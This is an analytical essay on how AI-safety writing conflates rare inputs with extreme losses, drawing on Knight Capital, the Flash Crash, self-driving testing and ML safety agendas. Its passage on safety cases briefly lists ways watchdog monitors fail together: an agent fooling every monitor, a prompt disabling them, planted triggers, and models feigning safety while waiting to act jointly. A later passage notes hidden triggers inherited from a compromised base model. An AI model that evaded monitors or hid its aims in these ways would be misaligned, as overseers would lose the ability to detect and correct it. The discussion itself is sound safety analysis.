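Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for convex problems, in which gradual improvement can't get stuck at a poor solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and Christiano argues only informally that something similar should hold there. Even when the stakes are low, he writes, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what an AI system is doing, with no single piece large enough to cause alarm.

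A developer has to limit both ρ and k to show that a system is in a low-stakes setting. A cap on each transaction does little good if the system makes a million transactions before anyone can intervene. Christiano adds that the system must be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or seize control of resources, since either would prevent the correction his argument depends on.

### Harm that spreads after the failure

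Some failures cause further failures, as when one infected computer infects others. Let R be the average number of failures that each failure directly causes. When R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, including itself. This average is 2 when R = 0.5 and 10 when R = 0.9.

The tail changes far more than the average does. If each failure causes a Poisson-distributed number of new failures with mean R, the chance that one failure grows to more than 100 is less than one in ten billion when R = 0.5, but about 8 per cent when R = 1. At R = 1, the chance of more than n failures falls only as 1/√n, a power law with a tail index of 1/2, until there is nothing left to fail. When R is above 1, the chain may never stop on its own.

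As in the model of growth and containment, the tail of the loss distribution depends on how the harm spreads and stops rather than on what started it. A rare input affects this tail if, for example, it starts a kind of failure that no monitoring system recognises, so responders take longer to stop it.

An investigator can estimate R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, by tracing recorded failures to the ones they caused. If R stays well below 1, or if solid barriers separate the parts of the system, spreading failures are unlikely to produce an extreme loss. But the estimate has to cover periods of strain, because R may be low on a quiet day and much higher when computers, staff or markets are close to their limits.

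### Extreme losses from ordinary inputs

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million while processing 212 small customer orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight installed code that reused a marker from an abandoned function, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When marked orders reached that server, they activated the old function. It no longer had a working check for when an order was complete, so the server kept buying and selling.

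In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second, at an average loss of $115 each. In Christiano's terms, ρ was small but k was in the millions. Knight had no automatic control to stop the orders when the firm exceeded its capital limits. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too, so a local fault became a common cause of failure across them.

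The discussion under *What's hard about long tails* cites Knight as evidence that trading programs "operate in the tails". That phrase fits the loss but not the inputs, which were ordinary retail orders. The other seven servers handled the same kind of order correctly until the attempted repair. The marker was new in live trading, because the trading programme began that morning, but Knight expected it to become routine. Knight therefore fits the claim that an extreme loss does not require a rare category of input. The discussion also blames a testing tool that someone connected to the real market, whereas the SEC traced the loss to the old code.

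The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 fits less well. A large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. When trading volume rose, the program sold faster, and a shortage of buyers soon affected individual shares too. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

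Most of that value returned the same day. The Dow closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), so it recovered about two thirds of its fall. But the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that worries about European debt had already pushed it down 2.5 per cent before the crash, or about 270 points with the index near 10,900. The sudden drop was therefore around 730 points, and the market recovered roughly nine tenths of it. Anyone who sold at the bottom still lost money, but most of that money went to the buyers.

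An automatic pause in E-Mini trading helped contain the fall by giving people time to reassess, according to the official findings reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). The $1 trillion figure is therefore a poor measure of lasting harm. Sell orders are common, but the one that triggered the crash, worth about $4.1 billion, was the largest one-day change of position by any trader in that contract that year, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Flash Crash is better evidence that losses can spread through feedback than that they can spread without an unusual trigger.

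### When other systems can catch the failure

Engineers routinely guard against rare failures with independent backups, and *Safety Cases* applies this approach to AI. A brake cable may snap so rarely that it never does in testing, but with enough cars on the road, one eventually will. Designers therefore install independent brakes on each wheel, so the driver can still stop unless all of them fail together. In the AI version, "watchdog" models check what an agent does, and three models must misbehave before a catastrophe can happen.

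If each of the three models fails on one request in 1,000, and the failures are independent, all three fail together on one request in a billion. But if one request in 100,000 also makes all three fail, the combined rate is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Making the individual models more reliable would barely change that rate. Even with full independence, a service that handles a billion requests a day would have one triple failure a day on average, so the amount of protection needed depends on how many requests the service handles.

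*Safety Cases* asks developers to list the ways in which models could fail together. Models trained on similar data may fail on the same inputs. An agent may find a way to fool every watchdog model monitoring it, or a user may find a prompt that both makes the agent misbehave and disables the watchdogs. An attacker could plant a trigger that affects all the models, and the models might also be pretending to be safe while they wait for a chance to act together. To address failures caused by similar training data, the paper proposes training the watchdogs on different data and measuring whether their mistakes still coincide. This works only for inputs that the developer thinks to test, which won't include a trigger known only to an attacker.

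Releasing a system in stages helps with independent failures, because developers can see the failure rate rise before failures are frequent enough to coincide. Joint failures may occur without this warning. *Safety Cases* also acknowledges that its list of causes is trustworthy only if the system's work doesn't change too much after testing. For example, if developers test an agent on problems that people can check, and then ask it to design proteins that nobody can evaluate, the new task could cause errors in both the agent and its watchdogs. The paper calls a single agent and its watchdogs "particularly dubious" because they see many of the same inputs, and expresses more confidence in large organisations of many such groups.

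Redundancy also fails when the backup has too little capacity or acts too late. Waymo's remote workers were a backup for individual cars and usually answered promptly, but the power cut made hundreds of cars request help from the same 70 workers at once. At Knight, people were the final backup, and they took 45 minutes to stop a program that was losing about $170,000 a second.

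## How arguments about self-driving cars join rarity to severity

Driving is the usual example of a long tail because situations on the road vary endlessly and an ordinary mistake can kill. Inputs to the bird identification app Merlin also vary widely, but its mistakes aren't dangerous.

Tech Brew quotes Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, as saying "the long tail is so darn long" that cars encounter new situations all the time. His example of an odd sight is a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Many of these situations are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed pole, and the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker is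 holding the pole, and the car should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Thirty features that can each be present or absent in a scene give about a billion combinations.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the crash rate of average American drivers at 1.9 per million miles and the fatal crash rate at about one per 100 million miles. On these figures, roughly one crash in 190 is fatal. A self-driving fleet that matched human drivers would have about ten fatal crashes in a billion miles. If unfamiliar situations made fatal crashes ten times as frequent, it would have about a hundred.

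But each of those hundred crashes could kill only the people in or near the vehicles involved. A single event could kill thousands only if it made many cars crash, as a faulty software update might. The San Francisco power cut similarly stopped many cars at once. The driving example therefore gives reason to expect that rare inputs will kill people, but not that a single rare input will kill thousands.

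### What a billion test miles would find

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) suggests that a developer who wants to show that a car has a critical mishap only once in 100 million miles should road-test it for three to ten times that distance. The upper end of that range, a billion miles, is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

He then supposes that the car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and that the developer fixes each type of surprise after seeing it. In his first example, there are 100 types, each occurring once every 100 million miles. In his second, there are 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The overall rate is the same in both, so the two cars are equally dangerous before the test.

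If a type comes up once in D miles on average, the chance that it doesn't appear in T miles of testing is

e^(−T/D).

For a billion test miles, this is about 1 in 22,000 in the first example and 99 per cent in the second:

| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Times each type appears in the test, on average | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of types seen | practically all | 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |

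Koopman says only that the first car, with luck, has had all its bugs fixed. The second car is hardly any safer than before, and even doubling the distance between its surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

The developer could use the Good–Turing estimate, which doesn't require knowing the number of types in advance. The second car would meet about 1,000 surprises during the test, and about 990 of them would each be the only one of its type. The estimate would therefore be that 99 per cent of later surprises would be of types the test had missed.

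Koopman's calculation needs only a very large number of types that are each very rare. All the types in each of his examples are equally common, so the calculation doesn't depend on a heavy tail or any other particular distribution shape. He nevertheless labels the real world a "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)" (the question mark is his), and his June 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warns that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could defeat a "drive/fail/fix" process.

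The calculation does not account for severity either. The blog post mentions "rare but dangerous events", and the slides call the surprises unsafe, but the result is 1.01 million miles whether a surprise causes a scraped bumper or a fatal collision. If just one of the 100,000 types would cause a disaster, a billion test miles would have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. The calculation explains why testing would probably miss such a type, but it is not evidence that one exists.

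### Lottery prizes and school buses

In his 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman defines the tail as "huge numbers of rare events" whose combined risk is too large to ignore. This definition describes a long tail of inputs, but his illustration also involves severity. He compares a severe car crash to winning the American lottery Powerball in reverse. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably see no grand prize, or even a $1 million prize, although these are in some sense the most important outcomes.

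Koopman remarks that a driver who bought three lottery tickets for every mile would be about as likely to win the grand prize as to die in a crash. Each ticket has a 1 in 292,201,338 chance of winning, so the driver would win about once per 97 million miles, close to the rate of fatal crashes that Liu and Feng give.

Edge cases resemble a lottery's grand prize in how rarely each occurs, but they form a different kind of tail. A lottery has only a handful of prize levels, and the grand prize matters because it can be hundreds of thousands of times larger than a $100 prize. Edge cases matter because there are so many of them, and a fatal crash isn't hundreds of thousands of times worse than other serious crashes. Grand prizes and edge cases are both likely to be missing from a sample. This is easy to remedy for the lottery because the official prize chart lists every prize with its odds, but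 nobody has such a chart for the road.

The essay's conclusion doesn't depend on the lottery. If many rare situations can each cause a serious crash, together they can make a car unacceptably dangerous, even if no crash is much worse than the rest.

Koopman makes a separate point that does concern severity: "Risk matters more than frequency in life-critical systems." Suppose one fault scrapes a bumper every 10 million miles, at a cost of $2,000, and another kills someone every billion miles, and a regulator values a death at $10 million. The first fault costs $200 per million miles and the second $10,000, so the developer should fix the fatal fault first, although it is a hundred times rarer. This would be true even if the car had only those two faults and no long tail.

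He also gives a reason why mistakes in unfamiliar situations might do more harm. Remote staff can turn a possible crash into a short delay only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Rarer situations would then lead to more severe harm, but only up to the damage that one car can do.

It is less clear how rare these situations have to be, because Koopman's definition of an edge case also covers situations that are common on the road but scarce in the training data. He adds that a self-driving car that makes a mistake has by definition encountered an edge case, unless its equipment is defective. On that definition, the claim that edge cases cause a car's mistakes is trivially true and is no evidence that unusual traffic situations cause them.

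Tech Brew reports that many robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's difficulties around school buses, don't count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common. By Koopman's definition, the school bus mistakes are edge cases. He cites a *Wired* article of March 2026 about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the reason is end-to-end learning, in which a developer trains the whole driving system together instead of designing its parts separately. This makes sophisticated behaviour easier to achieve, but it can be hard to work out which training data would remove an unwanted behaviour.

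School buses are a familiar input, and a self-driving car that fails to stop for one could kill a child. Collecting examples of stranger situations wouldn't remove that danger.

The case also casts doubt on the 2018 calculation's assumption that finding a problem leads to fixing it. If one fix in ten failed, ten of the 100 types in the first example would remain, and the car would meet a surprise every 10 million miles instead of every 22 billion. In the second example, failed fixes would make almost no difference, because the test finds so few of the types.

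### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, complain that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" loosely and without a formal definition. They argue that, whether or not the distribution of safety-critical events has a long tail, the problem is that such events are rare and that describing the road takes a very large number of variables, including the weather, the street layout and the behaviour of everyone on it. Most driving data therefore contain almost no information about the events a developer cares about. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity.

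The mathematical version of the argument concerns how neural networks learn. At each training step, a program takes a batch of examples, calculates which small changes to the network would improve its performance on each one, and averages the results. This average, called a gradient estimate, determines how the network changes. If one example in a million is safety-critical, a batch of 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none, so the network usually learns nothing about safety from that step.

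Liu and Feng compare this ordinary average with one that sets the contribution of every normal example to zero. They assume that normal examples contribute nothing on average, and that the squared size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether the example is safety-critical. Both averages then have the same expected value, but

variance of the ordinary average ≥ 10^r × variance of the average from critical examples only,

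where r = −log₁₀(p), and p is the share of examples that are safety-critical. If p is one in a million, r is 6 and the ordinary average has at least a million times the variance. They say that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, but their measure of rarity, r, is itself a logarithm. In terms of p, the factor simply doubles whenever p halves. They think the second assumption is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random.

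Liu and Feng begin by comparing the curse of rarity to the similar problem of having too few examples of rare categories. Existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle common classes with up to 1,000 times as many examples as rare ones, but in safety-critical driving tasks the ratio often exceeds a million.

A rare event can involve only common categories of object. Pedestrians and parked cars are both common, but it is rare, and dangerous, for a pedestrian to step out from behind a parked car just as a robotaxi arrives. A dangerous event can also consist of ordinary errors. Liu and Feng note that misidentifying an object in one frame of video may not matter, while misidentifying it in a sequence of frames can lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the probability of five errors in a row would be one in ten billion. Errors in successive frames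 are probably not independent, so real runs of errors should be more common than that, but they are still much rarer than single errors. A developer who collected pictures of unusual vehicles would learn little about either problem.

The curse of rarity also gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car has fewer crashes and near misses, which leaves its developer with less data for the next improvement. Rare object categories are different, because a car that gets better at recognising disco balls doesn't encounter fewer of them.

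Liu and Feng connect rarity to severity by definition, because they consider only safety-critical events. In their 2022 version, they advise developers to include near misses as well as crashes, so that a network can learn from successes too. A near miss and a twenty-car pile-up go into the same set, and the theorem uses only the size of that set. The curse of rarity is a good explanation of why it is hard to train self-driving cars to avoid crashes, but it doesn't concern how bad the worst crash could be.

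### A fire insurer with an infinite expected loss

*What's hard about long tails*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, discusses severity, then variety. Its first example is a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. Claims are low in most months but reach around $5 million about once a year and $25 million about once every ten years. In general, claims of around N million dollars occur once every N^1.5 months. According to the post, the insurer's expected monthly profit is negative infinity.

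The reason it gives is that a probability density proportional to 1/x^k has an infinite mean when k is greater than 1 and no greater than 2. Whether this applies to the insurer depends on what the 1.5 measures. If it is the exponent of the density, the chance that a month's claims exceed N million dollars falls only as N^(−0.5). The tail index is then 0.5, and the mean is infinite. If claims instead exceed N million dollars once every N^1.5 months, the tail index is 1.5 and the density exponent is 2.5. Assuming that the power law starts at $1 million, the Pareto formula gives a mean of

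αm/(α − 1) = 1.5 × $1 million / 0.5 = $3 million a month.

The table compares the two readings, with and without a limit of $10 billion on a month's claims:

| What 1.5 measures | Months with claims above $25 million | Expected monthly claims, no limit | Expected monthly claims, $10 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the density | 1 in 5 | infinite | $199 million |
| How often claims exceed a given size | 1 in 125 | $3 million | $2.98 million |

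The second reading fits the post's figures much better, because 125 months is about ten years. Under the first reading, claims would exceed $25 million more than twice a year. Under the second, the insurer still loses money, but only about $500,000 a month on average, and it could break even by raising premiums 20 per cent. Its losses would remain fat-tailed, with infinite variance, and the worst 1 per cent of months would account for about 22 per cent of all claims.

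A reader proposed the limit, suggesting that claims would reach $10 billion if every insured building burned down. By the post's formula, this would happen once in a million months, or about once in 83,000 years. The reader was right that the limit makes the expected loss finite, but wrong, on both readings, to conclude that the company would be profitable. Another reader added that claims could match a power law in every recorded case and still stop at a hard limit. Anyone who applies the model to a real risk therefore has to show that the power law continues to very large losses.

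The post's main lesson is about fixing problems one at a time. In its example, the insurer learns after each big fire how to prevent that sort of fire. After a few decades, it has eliminated 95 per cent of fires, including those that used to occur about once a year and once a decade. According to the post, the insurer's expected profit is still negative infinity because the largest fires remain.

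That is true if the mean is infinite. If the mean is $3 million, avoiding the smallest 95 per cent of monthly claims, those up to about $7.4 million, lowers expected claims to $1.1 million a month. The insurer then expects a profit of $1.4 million a month instead of a loss. It could still go bankrupt in a very bad month, but repairing problems one at a time would have helped a great deal.

The argument also assumes that fires of different sizes usually have different causes. If large fires are instead small ones that nobody contained in time, as in the model of growth and containment, preventing half of all ignitions halves the number of fires of every size, including the largest. The post adds that preventing moderate fires removes "warning bells", but one reader asked why moderate fires would warn of larger disasters with unrelated causes, such as a supervolcano eruption.

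### From the insurer to the car

The post then turns to a self-driving car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Its developers fix each problem as it comes up, but soon the easy ones are gone and the rest arise from interactions among half a dozen subsystems. With 100 subsystems, the post counts 100^6, or one trillion, places where a problem could occur. That figure counts each group of six subsystems once for every order in which they could be listed. There are about 1.2 billion different groups, still far too many to examine one by one.

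A reader objected that real failures look simpler, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it. The reader wrote that the number of possible failures is large, "but that doesn't make them likely, just numerous". This is a fair objection to using the trillion as evidence of danger, but the post also supposes that 30 per cent of the problems come from these interactions. If they cause 30 per cent of the dangerous trips, fixing everything else would lower the rate from one trip in 100 to about one in 333. As in Koopman's second example, which involves surprises rather than subsystems, further repairs would then make almost no difference.

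Fixing problems as they come up isn't enough for the insurer or the self-driving car's developer, but for different reasons. A few enormous claims can ruin the insurer, so a low enough limit on each payout would solve its problem. Limiting the damage from each crash wouldn't solve the developer's problem, because the car can fail in too many ways to fix one by one. The developer needs a method that works across many situations, including ones nobody has seen.

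The post's author accepted much of this when readers raised the objection about limits. The author replied that long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with significant but limited consequences, rather than from black swans, because the "magnitude of events is bounded". The author made an exception for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, because there the size of a single rare event does matter.

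This reply separates the two meanings of "tail" more clearly than the post does, but the exception needs a separate argument. The car example can't support it because the car's failures are limited in size, and the insurer example can't because the sizes of the insurer's claims are only assumptions in the post.

One reader pointed out that large technology companies build very complex software by fixing problems as they appear. The author agreed that their products are full of bugs, but said the companies would have gone out of business if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. Two programs with the same number of rare bugs can therefore need very different standards of testing, depending on how much harm the bugs can do.

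The same critic proposed a threshold instead of a power law. A product might win 1 per cent of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, half at 0.01 per cent, and nearly all at 0.001 per cent. Saying that the value is "in the long tail" would then mean only that the product has to be extremely reliable. Fixing problems one by one could make it reliable enough in some fields but not in others.

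### Mistakes and competent opposition

The critic distinguished between an AI system that makes mistakes and one that competently works against people. He or she expected mistakes, perhaps even fatal ones, but thought it very hard for a mistake to cause an existential catastrophe. A system would have to be trying to cause one. To succeed, it would need to cope well with new situations, since it would have no earlier existential catastrophe to learn from. A system that copes well with new situations should also handle the long tail of inputs, or at least learn to as it encounters them, so a car that misreads a strange scene is a poor model for this kind of danger.

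The first step in the critic's argument is the weakest. Knight Capital's runaway orders were a mistake that cost far more than any single decision behind them, but a brokerage's losses are far less severe than the end of humanity.

The critic also raised the counterargument that a system might carry its abilities into new situations but not the aims people intended it to have. The author thought this was roughly the right response, and argued that even with unlimited data and computing power, a system that predicted the world as well as possible could still misinterpret what people want in a long tail of unusual cases. The critic agreed that this was a reason for research, because nobody can be confident that the problem will solve itself, but did not agree that it made a bad outcome likely. The author put the chance that AI would have the right aims by default at no less than 20 per cent.

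In this version of the argument, the rare cases are gaps in the system's understanding of its instructions, and the harm can be severe because the system can act on those gaps. A capable system that searches widely for ways to meet its goal may choose a plan that exploits a gap, much as the planning program picks a plan it badly overestimates. The damage depends on what the system can do and what people have allowed it to control.

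## Whether machine learning safety agendas pass from one meaning to the other

Researchers write agendas to persuade colleagues to work on certain problems, so an agenda that confuses rare inputs with extreme losses could lead them to work on the wrong problem.

A text conflates the two meanings if it infers extreme losses from rare inputs without stating a condition that links them, as in "Delivery robots meet thousands of odd obstacles, so one day a robot will cause a billion-dollar loss." A text is only ambiguous if it uses one word for both meanings but infers nothing from the shared word. An accident log that lists both odd obstacles and warehouse fires as "tail events" is an example. The inference is sound if the text states the linking condition, as in "Delivery robots meet thousands of odd obstacles, and they all download the same map, so one odd entry in the map could stop every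 robot in the country."

"Sound" means only that the argument has no missing step, so the conclusion still lacks support if the robots don't share a map. Some paragraphs of a long document can fail the test even when others pass, so the test works best on passages.

### Stop signs between a market crash and a pandemic

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a research agenda with four parts: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in a system's surroundings). The robustness part begins with a section on "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness". Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an unexpected event with an extreme effect.

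The section's first example is the Flash Crash of 2010, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to automated trading systems that overreacted and created a feedback loop. The move from rare inputs to extreme harms is sound here, because a feedback loop can make a loss grow. They conclude that computer systems can both create and succumb to "long tail events", which here must mean very large losses.

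The next paragraph, on self-driving cars, describes a long tail of inputs. Some of the most basic concepts in the world are "long tailed", they write, and their example is the stop sign. It may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED display. A car should disregard a stop sign on a shirt, on the side of a bus or on an open gate, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

Hendrycks and colleagues then write that these events, though rare, are "extremely impactful", and cite Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. That book is about the sizes of quantities such as financial losses, so it can't show that an oddly placed stop sign leads to a large loss. They also give a separate reason to expect harm, that misreading a stop sign can directly cause a fatal crash. But this is just as true of an ordinary stop sign on a clear day, and it is a reason to expect deaths rather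 than extreme losses.

The gap shows in the paper's next examples, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, which it describes as "rare but extraordinarily impactful long tail events" that even groups of people struggled to handle. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the pandemic at about $20 trillion. If a misread stop sign killed five people, and a regulator valued each death at $10 million, 400,000 such crashes would cost as much. The sentence about impact therefore conflates two meanings of "long tail" by applying a theory of enormous losses to a list of unusual appearances.

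The section makes a better argument a few lines later. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that future systems will operate in larger and more connected environments with more feedback loops, which will lead to more extreme events. They cite Michael Mitzenmacher's history of models that generate power laws, an appropriate source because it deals with how large values arise. Connections and feedback are linking conditions, so this argument is sound whether or not inputs such as stop signs vary in appearance.

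They borrow similarly in their advice on testing, which recommends "wild" changes in conditions over "mild" ones and cites *The Misbehavior of Markets* by Benoit Mandelbrot and Richard Hudson. Mandelbrot called randomness wild when a single value can dominate the total, as a single day can dominate a decade of share prices. Hendrycks and colleagues call a change wild when it causes a large drop in accuracy, but that drop can't exceed 100 percentage points, however much harm the resulting mistakes cause.

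### "Unusual or extreme"

An appendix lists long tails as one of five kinds of hazard and defines them as "unusual or extreme events from a long tail distribution". The definition works well for losses because small losses usually outnumber large ones, so an extreme loss is also an unusual one. The two meanings may be so easy to confuse because people who think about the size of losses get used to large ones being rare, and can then easily assume that rare things are large. That assumption fails for kinds of input. A stop sign on a shirt, for example, is unusual but isn't at the extreme of any scale.

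The same appendix mentions "feedback loops, which can create long tails". This fits large losses, since feedback can make a loss grow but doesn't account for unusual inputs such as a stop sign printed on a shirt. The appendix also gives the stock market crash of 1987 as a long tail event that a few people foresaw, to show that such events aren't always complete surprises. On its own, the appendix is ambiguous rather than mistaken, because it mostly uses the term for large losses, but its word "unusual" also covers inputs like the stop sign.

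A footnote in the appendix counts strongly in the agenda's favour. It describes risk as the prevalence of a hazard, multiplied by the amount of exposure to it, multiplied by its harmful effect. In the footnote's example, a fan makes wet floors less common, a warning sign keeps people off them, and a young adult who slips is less likely to be badly hurt than an elderly person. Applying this formula to stop signs makes it clear that the variety of signs concerns only prevalence. But "effect" covers both the chance that a system fails when it encounters a hazard and the damage if it does, and research on robustness usually measures only the chance of failure.

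Elsewhere, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish rarity from severity. They suggest that a program for detecting anomalies could also sort them into negligible nuisances and potential dangers, which would make no sense if every unusual input were dangerous. They recommend agents that prefer reversible actions. They also warn that many models now derive from a single earlier one, so if that model were compromised, it could pass a hidden trigger to all of them. This risk combines an attacker with a common cause. The agenda therefore contains the material for a sound argument, but the paragraph on stop signs doesn't use it.

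### How the terms changed

A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defined a tail risk as "a low-probability risk that can carry large consequences". This definition includes both rarity and severity, so readers don't have to infer one from the other. The paper also refers to "long-tail risks" in general, and it lists "long-tails", along with adversaries and unknown unknowns, among the reasons why no real system is perfectly reliable. In that list the phrase is ambiguous, but it probably means the endless variety of situations a system can face.

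They express risk as a rough equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

"Hazard" covers both severity and prevalence, and the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. Making chemical leaks half as common reduces the hazard by the same amount as making each leak half as damaging, although only the second change makes the worst leak less damaging. The equation is less helpful in this respect than the 2021 wet-floor footnote, which keeps prevalence separate.

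An extended version divides the result by people's ability to cope. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would have no limit. This argument is about irreversibility and doesn't depend on whether the loss of control began with a strange input.

They also measure reliability in "nines". A process that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines of reliability, so 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. For existential catastrophes, they calculate that each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. If the chance of such a catastrophe fell from 1 per cent per century to 0.1 per cent, the average wait would rise from about 10,000 years to about 100,000. The calculation is correct if the nines measure the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A developer who improves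 a car's reading of stop signs from two nines to three also gains a nine, but this doesn't extend civilisation's expected lifespan unless misreading fewer signs also makes existential catastrophe less likely.

In this paper's appendix of research directions, the entry on robustness covers only adversaries. "Unexpected rare events" come under anomaly detection, which aims to detect unusual cases so that a person can review them or the system can switch to a cautious fallback. This is a substantial change from 2021. A system that hands an unusual request to a person can limit the loss even if it cannot produce the right answer.

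By the time he wrote his textbook, Hendrycks was using "long-tailed" for severity. In the section *Tail Events and Black Swans*, he applies the word to areas where rare and extreme events can dominate expected impact, and an appendix on *Long-Tailed and Thin-Tailed Distributions* compares the two types in more detail. In the review question about sharks and wildfires, he asks students what share of total harm comes from the few largest events, whether those events determine the total, whether a single event can grow, and how well anyone can predict the size of the next one.

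By the textbook's questions, misread stop signs are thin-tailed, like shark attacks, even though the stop sign was the main example of something long-tailed in 2021. The deadliest crash accounts for a tiny share of all road deaths, one crash can't grow to involve thousands of cars, and it's easy to predict that the next will kill between nobody and a handful of people. The textbook's argument is sound, because it attributes the severity of wildfires to the way they spread, but its vocabulary is the opposite of what most machine learning researchers would expect.

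### Rare and catastrophic by definition

Other writers avoid the inference by using "black swan" for events that are both rare and extremely harmful. Kolt (2024), in a law review article, applies the term to "catastrophic tail events", such as the COVID-19 pandemic. His worries include automated systems that manipulate what people read and destabilise political institutions. Such harm could come from systems working as usual, without any rare inputs.

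*Safety Cases* defines a black swan as "a rare but catastrophic failure" and then argues that redundancy makes black swans unlikely to be catastrophic. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, because every black swan is catastrophic by definition. The reasoning is still sound, because it makes the severity of a failure depend on whether the backups fail too.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, give a more careful definition. They argue that black swans don't require a changing world, because people can misjudge a world that stays the same. Their main example is the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, when, on their account, little changed in the final 72 hours except investors' perception of the bank. Suppose that an action in some state of the world leads to a reward R, which is negative for a loss, and that people perceive the reward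 as u(R). The action is a black swan if it meets two conditions:

1. High risk: R − u(R) < −C, where C is a large constant. The true loss is worse than the perceived loss by more than C.
2. Rarity: the event has a real probability above zero but below some small number ε, and people treat it as impossible.

Neither condition follows from the other, so the definition passes the test. However, "high risk" here means a large mistake about a loss, not a large loss. If C is $1 million, a default is high-risk when it costs a lender $5 million and the lender expected to lose $100,000. An explosion that would cost a factory $1 billion is not high-risk if the owner knows that figure.

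Lee and colleagues also assume that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. Suppose that R_max is $1 million and a black swan occurs in fewer than one step in a million. It then adds less than $1 per step to the expected loss. Whether that matters depends on R_max and the number of steps, and the definition specifies neither. Lee and colleagues criticise methods that measure risk by variance for ignoring fat tails, but their own definition doesn't require losses to have fat tails. Their list of real examples mixes the two meanings much as the 2021 agenda did, placing bankruptcies and COVID-19 alongside self-driving cars in unforeseen weather.

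Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, build on this work to argue that AI systems should be "antifragile", another of Taleb's terms, meaning that they improve when something goes wrong. In a footnote they define black swans as catastrophic events to which a system's current model gives almost no probability or too low a cost. Their formal definition is different. It compares the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the policy that looks best to someone who has a mistaken picture of the world, and measures how much worse the second one does in reality:

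Δ = V(best policy) − V(policy that looks best),

where V is the value each policy achieves in the real world. A black swan occurs when this gap is large. But a gap can be large without any rare or catastrophic event. If a shop's program misjudges what customers will pay and loses $1 on each of a million orders, Δ is $1 million. Jin and Lee go on to describe a case in which the policy runs into states that are far worse than expected, which restores severity, but the definition itself doesn't require it.

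Jin and Lee then argue that such events are inevitable. They show that if the chosen policy looks better than it is by at least c, while the best policy is misjudged by at most e and looks at most d worse than the chosen one, then the chosen policy is actually worse than the best by at least c − d − e. With c at $10 million and the other two at $1 million each, the gap is at least $8 million. This bound is large only because c is large, so the result assumes the severity rather than proving it. Jin and Lee more or less acknowledge this when they write that black swans are inevitable wherever the environment can "support severely negative, low-probability outcomes". This linking condition makes this part of their argument sound on severity.

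The word "inevitable" is harder to accept. The argument for it relies on a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken beliefs lead to catastrophe. This shows at most that a disastrous mistake is possible, not that anyone will make it. The theorem also can't hold for every such environment if "catastrophe" means a large absolute loss. For example, if each step costs between $0 and $100, no ten-step policy can do more than $1,000 worse than the best one. A further argument is that AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least one camp must be wrong. That is true, but if the pessimists are wrong, the result is a missed benefit, not a catastrophe.

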